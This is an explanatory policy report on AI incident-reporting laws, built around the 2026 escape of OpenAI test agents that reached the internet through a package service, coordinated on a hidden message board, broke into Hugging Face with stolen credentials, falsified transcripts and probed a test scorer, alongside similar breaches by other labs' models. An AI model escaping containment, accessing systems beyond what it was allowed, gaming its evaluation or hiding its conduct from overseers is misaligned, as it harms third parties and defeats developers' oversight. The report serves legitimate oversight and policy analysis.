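# Reporting AI cyber incidents that fall short of catastrophe: what current laws miss and how to write a broader trigger

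## What a precursor incident is and how a reporting duty is built

Incident reporting is the practice of telling an authority, an industry body or the public when a technology has failed or come close to failing. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have run such systems for decades, but reporting mandates for AI are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that only China and the European Union had adopted one for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models, to report a "critical safety incident". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting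 incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

Most existing rules are written for events that have already hurt people or done great damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's emergency office said the event did not meet the threshold in the state's law. Whether a law should cover such an event, and how to word it, depends on a few concepts that safety engineers developed long before AI.

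### Incident, near miss and precursor

Suppose a pan of oil catches fire at night in an apartment block. The smoke alarm has a dead battery, and the fire door to the stairwell is propped open. A neighbour who happens to be awake smells the smoke and smothers the flames, and the only damage is a scorched wall. This is an incident in the ordinary sense, because something went wrong and did harm. If the oil had only smoked and the cook had taken it off the stove in time, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

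The fire that night only scorched a wall, but it was more serious than the damage suggests. A fatal fire in the building needs a flame, a silent alarm, an open door and nobody awake. The first three conditions were met, but someone was awake. Safety engineers would call this a precursor incident, an event that does little or no harm itself but completes part of a sequence that could end in much greater harm. Some precursors are near misses and others do real damage on a small scale. Whether an event counts as a precursor depends on how much of the sequence took place. If the alarm had worked and the door had been shut, the same scorched wall would still be an incident, but hardly a precursor.

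Suppose an AI company tests an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from outside systems. The agent finds a flaw in the sandbox, reaches the open internet, guesses a password and copies files from another firm's server before its staff shut the agent out. That firm spends a week cleaning up. Nobody is hurt, but the agent has escaped containment, broken through another firm's defences and acted outside the limits its developer set, which is what "loss of control" means in this field. If the server had belonged to a hospital, the same steps might have done far more harm. The Hugging Face break-in was an incident of this kind. Calling an AI event a precursor involves more judgement than calling a kitchen fire one, because fire engineers know the steps to a fatal fire quite well, while nobody has an agreed list of the steps from an escaped agent to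 mass harm.

### Where the official definitions disagree

Official texts differ on whether an event without harm counts as an "incident". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), reserves the term "AI incident" for events that lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The paper calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the same two definitions in a framework offered as a global benchmark. The World Internet Conference's glossary also ties the word "incident" to consequences. *Open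 Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mostly does the same in defining the "serious incidents" that companies must report.

Other definitions count near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a separate tier of "issues" for mere risks. Wei and Heim also count near misses. In their account, a hazard is a flaw in the system, a situation arises once the flaw interacts with the outside world, and the situation leads to either a near miss or a harm event. In radiation protection, ICRPaedia's *Incident* (2019), adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary, also includes any unintended event whose "potential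 consequences" are not negligible for safety.

Much of this is vocabulary. A legislature that follows the OECD can still require reports of near misses by covering hazards as well as incidents, and Perset and Aranda leave that choice to each jurisdiction. But a statute that requires reports only of events that meet the harm test will miss them.

The sandbox escape described above did some damage. It probably counts as an AI incident under the OECD's wording, because Perset and Aranda include financial and reputational harm to organisations under harm to property. It may also be a "serious AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or worse. Yet a law that requires reports only of *serious AI incidents* would not cover it, because the harm that actually occurred was modest.

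### Why safety fields collect precursors

Catastrophes are too rare to learn from, but the failures that combine to cause them happen often enough to study. For example, if a plant has a thousand emergencies a year and four independent safeguards that each fail in one emergency out of ten, all four will fail together on average once in ten thousand emergencies. An inspector who studies only disasters would wait about ten years for the first one. In that time, a colleague who records partial failures would collect about a thousand failures of each safeguard and about 36 emergencies in which exactly three of the four failed. The colleague could use those records to estimate how often disasters will happen before one has occurred. Nuclear regulators make this calculation for real events.

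Assuming that safeguards fail independently makes a plant look safer than it is. Real safeguards share software, power supplies and tired staff, so one cause can disable several of them together. Analysts can learn about these shared causes from events in which several safeguards failed at once, but not from counts of single failures. This is a good reason to want reports of precursors in particular and not just any mishap.

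Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and under 1% caused major harm. Another medical estimate they cite is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. For AI, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) claims more cautiously that every serious incident "may have antecedents in lower severity incidents".

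*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) collects several precedents from the rules of other fields. International aviation rules require investigation of near misses without blame, and the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. The closest parallel to an escaped AI agent comes from public health. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report any occurrence of smallpox or SARS, even a single case, because a case that does little harm compared with an epidemic may lead to one.

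Gomez and colleagues argue that requiring a report before serious harm has occurred is justified when three conditions hold together: there is little time left to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can observe both the path to the harm and the harm itself. An agent loose in another company's systems fits the third condition very well, since the developer has the agent's logs and the victim sees the damage. It fits the second less well, because nobody has shown that a break-in of this kind would probably have led to catastrophe. A sceptic can fairly add that escaped agents, unlike smallpox, have no record of killing people.

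Another reason for caution is that hospital near misses include many routine slips, so their number is a poor guide to how many could have killed a patient. Wei and Heim apply the lesson to AI only if AI failures occur in similar proportions, which is hard to check because Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that overly inclusive criteria in other fields have sometimes buried useful reports among too many others. They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms. This is a serious objection to collecting every near miss, but a weaker one to collecting only precursors, a much smaller group, provided that somebody can define them.

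### The seven elements of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has to settle seven matters, even when it is written as a single sentence requiring a developer to report an incident within a set number of days.

| Element | What the drafter must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Which companies or people the duty binds | In California, a frontier developer: a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations |
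| Which event | The kind of occurrence that counts | Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| How severe | The level of harm or danger the event must reach | Death or bodily injury |
| From what moment the clock runs | The event itself, its discovery, or confirmation of the facts | Wei and Heim favour a first report shortly after discovery, with details to follow |
| To whom | A regulator, an emergency office or a body without enforcement powers | In California, the Office of Emergency Services |
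| With what confidentiality | Who may see the report and the reporter's name | NASA removes identifying details from the aviation safety reports it collects |
| With what penalty | What silence costs, and whether a report can be used against its sender | The US aviation regulator generally cannot punish people on the strength of those reports |

Published checklists break reporting down differently from the table. Bommasani and colleagues name four elements: the events, the information to report about them, the parties who report and the parties who receive the reports. Wei and Heim use seven dimensions to describe whole reporting systems, including voluntary ones, so they also cover the policy goal and what the recipient does after receiving a report. The elements in the table are a more direct test of whether a particular event is reportable.

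A company must report an event only if the law covers the company, the event is of a listed kind, and its severity reaches the stated level. Even a very severe event does not have to be reported if the law doesn't cover the company or list that kind of event.

If the agent that broke into the server came from a start-up whose model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, California's duty on frontier developers would not apply to the start-up, however serious the break-in was.

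A reporting duty can fail just as completely when it describes the event badly. Wei and Heim recount a study of American data-breach laws, some of which exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key, even though the encryption no longer protected anybody. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Vague wording creates a different problem, because companies can dispute what it covers. When American road-safety rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for the same faults.

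Precursors most often fall outside a reporting duty because of its severity threshold. California's list of critical safety incidents includes the theft of a frontier model's weights, but, in the text that Sidhu and colleagues quote, only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". This excludes a case where a thief has copied the weights but not yet used them. Gomez and colleagues object that the developer may well detect the theft but never learn of the harm, which would happen later and on someone else's machines. The duty then depends on a fact the company cannot reliably discover. One item on California's list requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

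Strict terms elsewhere in the law do not close this kind of gap. California allows 15 days for an ordinary report and 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but neither deadline applies to an event outside the definition. The office that should have received the report usually has no way of knowing that it is missing.

Once a duty to report exists, its deadline, recipient, confidentiality rules and penalties determine how quickly and frankly companies report. The consequences needed for accountability can make a system worse for learning, which works best when reporters have nothing to fear. Wei and Heim find that systems which pursue both learning and accountability are rare. Fear of consequences can also have benefits. The study of data-breach laws found that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1%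 on average, possibly because firms dropped unsafe practices.

### Safety reporting and security reporting

Reporting rules also come from two traditions. Safety reporting covers harm that a system does to people outside it, while security reporting covers attacks by outsiders on the system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional security reporting assumes a clear attacker, who exploits a weakness, and a clear victim, who operates the weak system. The operator can usually patch the weakness. Wei and Heim add that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. The traditions also treat disclosure differently, because news of a hazard helps others avoid it, while news of an unpatched weakness may help the next attacker.

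An AI agent that breaks into a third party's systems fits neither pattern neatly. Its developer would treat the event as a safety matter because the AI harmed somebody else, while the company whose server it entered would treat it as an ordinary security breach. The agent's conduct meets a standard definition of an attack, used by Pustozerova and colleagues, that includes any attempt to gain unauthorised access to an asset. But there may be no malicious person behind the attack. The intruder is a product under test, and its developer may not have lost any data or suffered the kind of breach that security rules usually describe.

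The victim of an intrusion by an AI agent can describe what happened but cannot see the agent's instructions, permissions or logs, so it cannot tell why the agent broke in or whether it will do so again. The developer can explain much of this. Safety laws put the duty to report on the developer, but a severity test that counts deaths and injuries suits physical accidents better than stolen passwords.

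Even the research literature gives little attention to escaped agents. Pustozerova and colleagues mention the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents exceeded their limits and gained unauthorised access to external systems, but they study attacks on agents and suggest only that their way of describing an agent could also be used when the agent is the attacker. Wei and Heim set aside incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, while noting that safety and security failures can occur together. They see two ways to handle the overlap, either separate reporting systems or a single system that routes each report to the right office. When an agent escapes, the risk with separate systems is that the victim's report can go to one office and the developer's to another, or to none, with nobody responsible for combining them.

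## Establishing the facts: the 2026 incidents and how each became known

Whether a law covers an incident often depends on small facts, such as the day a company learned of it, what the intruder copied, and whether the model was under test at the time. The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented of the 2026 incidents because three parties investigated it. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs it recovered while fighting off the intruder. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. The third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts, within dates and topics agreed with the company.

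The three accounts mostly agree on what happened but differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI's account of what it knew beforehand also changed considerably between July and August.

### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI was measuring how well its models can hack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on July 21, that the evaluation prompts models to attempt advanced attacks so that the company can estimate their maximum capability. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof.

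This kind of estimate is too low if the model refuses to attack, so OpenAI ran the test without the automated filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. It relied on the sandbox to contain the agents, which had no direct internet access but could install software packages through a service inside OpenAI's network.

Two models took part, according to OpenAI's technical report, though early press coverage put the number at three. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public. The other was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It did most of the hacking.

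Many of the agents had tasks they probably could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198. METR adds that the test's designers had unintentionally included some tasks whose specified flaw could not be exploited.

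### The warnings before July 8

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for about two months before the break-in. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

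On May 26, 46 days before agents entered Hugging Face's internal systems, agents in a separate research workload found access tokens that six Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. They used tokens from this set to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there that relayed their web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, but it was still unauthorised use of other people's accounts.

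On June 26 agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and noticed the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents carried on until the overloaded service failed late on July 4. Responders discovered the takeover on July 5, shut down the service and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on July 6 and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

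OpenAI says it carried on because the leaders in charge of the July 5 response did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. That may be true of the leaders, but according to the company's own timeline, responders had seen the message board eight days earlier, on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

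### The break-in

On July 8, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the rebuilt package service and reached the internet again. They also set up a new message board, which grew quickly. METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them used the main board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On the afternoon of July 11, those 700 were the great majority of the agents using the board, and roughly 60% of the messages were about the attack.

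The agents divided the work among themselves, with no person directing them. Some looked for credentials, some looked for weaknesses, and others coordinated. At least some recognised that they had left their assigned task. One reasoned that using a leaked token against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized". When another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's machines, a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

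*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's timeline of the attack. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of July 9 and the afternoon of July 13. It includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number is probably higher. An action is something like a single command, and many took place before the agents reached Hugging Face. On July 9 they took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. They entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, on Saturday, July 11. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to administrator-level control across several groups of machines.

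Why the agents wanted to get in is less certain. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat by stealing the solutions to the test, and OpenAI gave the same explanation on July 21. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and OpenAI's August summary supports this. Most of the agents had already worked out their flags by a shortcut, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

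METR had better evidence of motive than Hugging Face, which inferred the motive from recovered commands. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, but they were so long that it used AI tools to analyse them, and it warns that those tools are often unreliable. The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no wish to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

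### What the agents took

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. OpenAI's technical report describes a deeper intrusion:

- The agents ran their own code on 41 of the production processes that handle datasets, and took full control of at least one production machine.
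- They downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code.
- They collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services.
- They altered one private code repository and proposed a change to the code, which never reached Hugging Face's released software.

Customers lost much less. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related test. The agents also read some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. However, OpenAI found that the agents had copied some private data into public datasets, which exposed it beyond the agents themselves.

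Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Its notice does not give the cost of this work. Neither company has described any physical injury.

In an update on July 28, OpenAI said that during the attack its models had used exposed credentials to enter four customer accounts on four other services. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. OpenAI also mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations" but did not describe them further in that update.

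### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, with monitoring software that uses AI to sort real alarms from noise. Dubach, a writer who summarises the company's timeline on his website, dates the end of the agents' access to July 13. On July 16 Hugging Face announced the break-in and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. By then it knew that the attacker was an AI agent system, but not whose model the system used.

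OpenAI got in touch on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Just after noon UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research network, where agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems again. Over the next few hours, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert.

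The connection to Hugging Face emerged on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, two of which it had already replaced while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

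In that announcement OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August timeline supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI discovered its agents attacking its own network six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended. Hugging Face found the break-in, and the two companies identified its source together, because OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the two incidents.

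The intervals below follow from these dates, counted in calendar days.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see forbidden internet access (about May 26) | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in (July 20) | about 55 |
| OpenAI finds that agents have taken over its package service (July 5) | Agents enter Hugging Face (July 11) | 6 |
| Agents regain internet access (July 8) | The alert that leads OpenAI to stop the test (July 19) | 11 |
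| Agents enter Hugging Face (July 11) | Hugging Face announces the break-in (July 16) | 5 |
| Agents enter Hugging Face (July 11) | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in (July 20) | 9 |
| Hugging Face announces the break-in (July 16) | OpenAI connects its agents to it (July 20) | 4 |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in (July 20) | OpenAI announces this publicly (July 21) | 1 |

Once OpenAI knew, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, when OpenAI either did not know its agents were on the internet or had seen signs but not connected them. A deadline that starts when a company "discovers" an incident would therefore have done little to speed up the July announcement, unless the law counted the sightings of late May, June 27 or July 5 as discoveries.

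Those earlier events took longer to become public. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the message board or the escapes in May. The company described earlier incidents from training in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and gave a full account on August 26, 92 days after agents first used the package service to reach the internet.

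### The other incidents

None of the other cases has a public record as detailed as this one.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, and it ran on 15 systems. If the first breach was in April, at least three months passed before the public heard of it. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

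These breaches are separate from an earlier, better-known escape. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then found a way to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do. Only that last step fits the definition of loss of control, because the researcher had asked for the escape itself.

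Meta's systems, like Anthropic's, gained unauthorised access to the production systems of outside organisations, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* says that Meta acknowledged finding such hacking by its systems. Neither report names the organisations or dates the events. In July, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed a containment failure. It cautioned that the other developers' silence did not mean that nothing had happened, a warning that Meta's later admission supports.

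**OpenAI model's GitHub post.** On July 20, a day before announcing its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model. According to KQED, the model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. As KQED describes it, the episode had no obvious victim, unlike the break-in.

Autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters connected them to OpenAI in September, Mission Local reports. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident before journalists brought it to light. The owner of an ordinary website may have none of the security staff, forensic experts or large public audience that Hugging Face had when agents broke in, and may never learn that the intruder was an AI agent or whose agent it was.

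On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and had reported the event by September 25. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), presents this as the reason OpenAI then paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead ties the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The escape did little or no harm, but it matters because it happened during training and after OpenAI had promised tighter controls.

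### The dates side by side

The table gives OpenAI's May, June and July incidents separate rows because a law may treat them as separate events. Dashes mark facts not yet established. The last column matters because some rules, including part of California's, treat a model's conduct during an evaluation differently from its conduct at other times.

| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Victim or government told | Made public | Who found it | Harm | In an evaluation? |
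|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use Hugging Face users' tokens | May 26 | Unclear; staff saw related activity in late May | – | By August 26 | OpenAI | Unauthorised use of accounts | Apparently not; a research workload |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package service | June 26 to July 5 | June 27 (alert), July 5 (takeover) | July 6, the software's maker | By August 26 | OpenAI | Internal outage | Yes |
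| Hugging Face break-in | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | Law enforcement by July 16; Hugging Face learned the source on July 20 | July 16 (break-in), July 21 (source) | Hugging Face | Theft of private data, code and credentials | Yes |
| Takeover of OpenAI's research cluster | July 19 | July 19 | – | By August 26 | OpenAI | Exposure of 956 internal secrets | Yes |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | – | – | July 30 | – | Three breaches; malicious package on 15 systems | Yes |
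| German website | May | – | – | September | Reuters made the link to OpenAI | Hijacked website | – |
| OpenAI training run | September 20 | By September 25 | – | By September 25 | – | None reported | No; training |

The column on notifying victims and governments has the most gaps. Hugging Face went to law enforcement within days. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but the reported remark doesn't include a date or the name of an agency. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the incidents came to light through a mandatory report to an AI regulator. They became known because a victim noticed, a developer chose to publish or a reporter investigated.

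A list compiled this way leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or that a developer noticed and kept to itself. It also makes more open companies look worse. OpenAI has the most rows in the table partly because it published a minute-by-minute chronology, and nobody can tell from public information whether its agents escape more often than its competitors' agents.

### California's count of more than 80

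A lawsuit provides the best evidence that the public list of incidents is incomplete. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. NPR reports that Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". He says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found on their own.

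The figure is the attorney general's account of what OpenAI admitted, and no court has tested it. OpenAI's spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the figure in the statements that NPR and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quoted. He said the lawsuit singled OpenAI out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, and that the company had cooperated with the attorney general.

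Even if the number is right, it does not mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest that the others were similar. But an agent is also out of its developer's control when it visits a web page without permission or leaves a note for another agent somewhere off limits, and both happened in May. OpenAI said on July 28 that it had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the break-in, though the review was still going on and the lawsuit came more than three months later.

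The total also depends on what counts as one event. The Hugging Face break-in involved about 700 agents in many separate test runs over several days, and reached accounts at several companies. An investigator could count it as one loss of control, one per run, or one per agent. Without knowing which rule was used, readers can't treat the figure of 80 as a failure rate or use it to compare OpenAI with another developer. If OpenAI did make the admission, the figure still supports the conclusion that the company had identified many more cases of agents exceeding their limits than it had made public.

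## Checking an incident against the California, New York and Illinois laws

When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face on July 11, 2026, only California had a frontier AI law in force. New York and Illinois had passed laws with the same definition of a reportable event, but neither had taken effect. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident under a state AI law therefore depends on a few lines of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53.

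Few people doubt that SB 53 binds OpenAI. The duty to report falls on any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The law defines a frontier model by its training, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the hacking. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) treat both models involved as frontier models. The disagreement is about whether the event was a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event.

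### The kinds of incident that require harm

Accessing, copying or altering a frontier model's weights without authorisation counts if it leads to death or bodily injury. Nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face has published suggests that the agents accessed a frontier model's weights. They took source code, datasets and credentials, and nobody was injured, so the break-in meets neither condition.

SB 53 defines this item twice, so anyone checking an incident against it needs the right definition. The version in the whistleblower chapter also covers weight thefts that cause only property damage. That version helps determine which employees the law protects when they speak up, but it does not widen the company's duty to report. The mismatch may be left over from an earlier draft.

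Loss of control of a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but the phrase fits agents that left their sandbox and attacked another company for days without their developer's knowledge. The incident falls outside this item only because nobody was injured. If the agents had broken into a hospital's network and one patient had suffered even a minor physical injury as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it. California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control, but each is reportable under this item only if it injured somebody.

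The third item is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk, as the California Legislature defined it, combines a type of conduct with a scale of damage. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
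- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Hugging Face break-in matches the second and third of these descriptions. It was a cyberattack that the agents organised among themselves, and they had to evade OpenAI's control to carry it out. OpenAI could reply that its monitoring tools ran throughout, but the oversight has to be "meaningful", and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week after the attack ended.

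The break-in does not meet the scale requirement. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Property includes intangible property, so stolen code and data can count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price cannot. Hugging Face has not published the clean-up cost, but there is no sign that it came near $1 billion.

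This item probably doesn't cover the break-in. A risk normally materializes when the feared outcome happens, which here means mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Arnold and Llerena also read the item as requiring harm on that scale. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the item refers simply to "harm", with no minimum amount. On that argument, an escaped agent is itself a catastrophic risk, and any damage it does is harm from that risk. But if any smaller harm were enough, the numbers in the definition would have almost no effect on what companies must report.

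California's legislators therefore foresaw this type of event. They described an autonomous cyberattack by a model that had evaded its developer's control, but they required a report only if the attack caused a disaster.

Legislators also added the requirement of actual harm late and deliberately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 11, 2025 hearing, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. One change narrowed "certain categories of critical safety incidents" to those that actually result in harm, which makes it hard to argue that a court should read the injury requirement loosely. Yet according to the same analysis, reporting is meant to catch potential harms before they grow into catastrophes, which a company cannot do if it reports only after people have died.

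### Deception of the developer

The legislature left one kind of critical safety incident without any requirement of injury or damage. It concerns a model that deceives its own developer, and it is the only item that could plausibly make the break-in reportable. All of these conditions must hold:

- a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques";
- it uses them "against the frontier developer";
- its aim is "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer;
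- this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior";
- the manner of the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

**Deceiving OpenAI.** Arnold and Llerena could fairly suggest in their July commentary that the agents had just used every available means to solve their task, because public reporting did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR reported that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. OpenAI relies on such records to find out what its agents have done, so falsifying them looks a lot like deceiving the developer.

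The purpose of the false entries is less clear. Most of the agents had found their answers by a shortcut and believed that an automatic scorer would check their method. Some may have altered the record to get a better mark rather than to mislead OpenAI's security staff. A scorer is arguably a form of monitoring, but a court might well distinguish cheating on a test from hiding an escape. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the altered passages with enough context to show what each one concealed.

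Much of the agents' other conduct was hostile but not deceptive in the sense SB 53 requires. Exploiting an unknown flaw in the package service defeated one of OpenAI's controls, but it was closer to a break-in than to deception. Using stolen credentials at Hugging Face was deceptive, but it deceived Hugging Face, and SB 53 counts only deception of the developer. The malicious package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 published on a public software library may have fooled the people who installed it, but that is not evidence that the model deceived Anthropic.

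**The exemption for evaluations.** KQED reported in July that California's law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". This reading has some support. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking and had prompted them to attempt advanced attacks. Hacking is mostly getting around security controls, and skilled attackers cover their tracks. If "this behavior" means defeating security controls in general, a hacking test is designed to elicit it.

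But the words "this behavior" directly follow a narrower description, of a model deceiving its own developer to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. The ExploitGym test was instead meant to measure how well agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI relied on the sandbox to contain the agents while they tried, so it can hardly have designed the test to make them escape and falsify their records. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar conclusion, though they say only that this condition is "arguably met".

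The likely reason for the exemption supports the same conclusion. Companies sometimes stage situations to find out whether a model will lie to them, and a law that required a report each time it did would punish careful testing. That reason does not apply when a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, and such deception is more informative because nobody was looking for it. Anthropic's test of Mythos in April comes closer to qualifying for the exemption, because a researcher had asked the model to break out of an isolated system. But the exemption would cover the model's further step onto the open internet only if the test was designed to elicit that as well.

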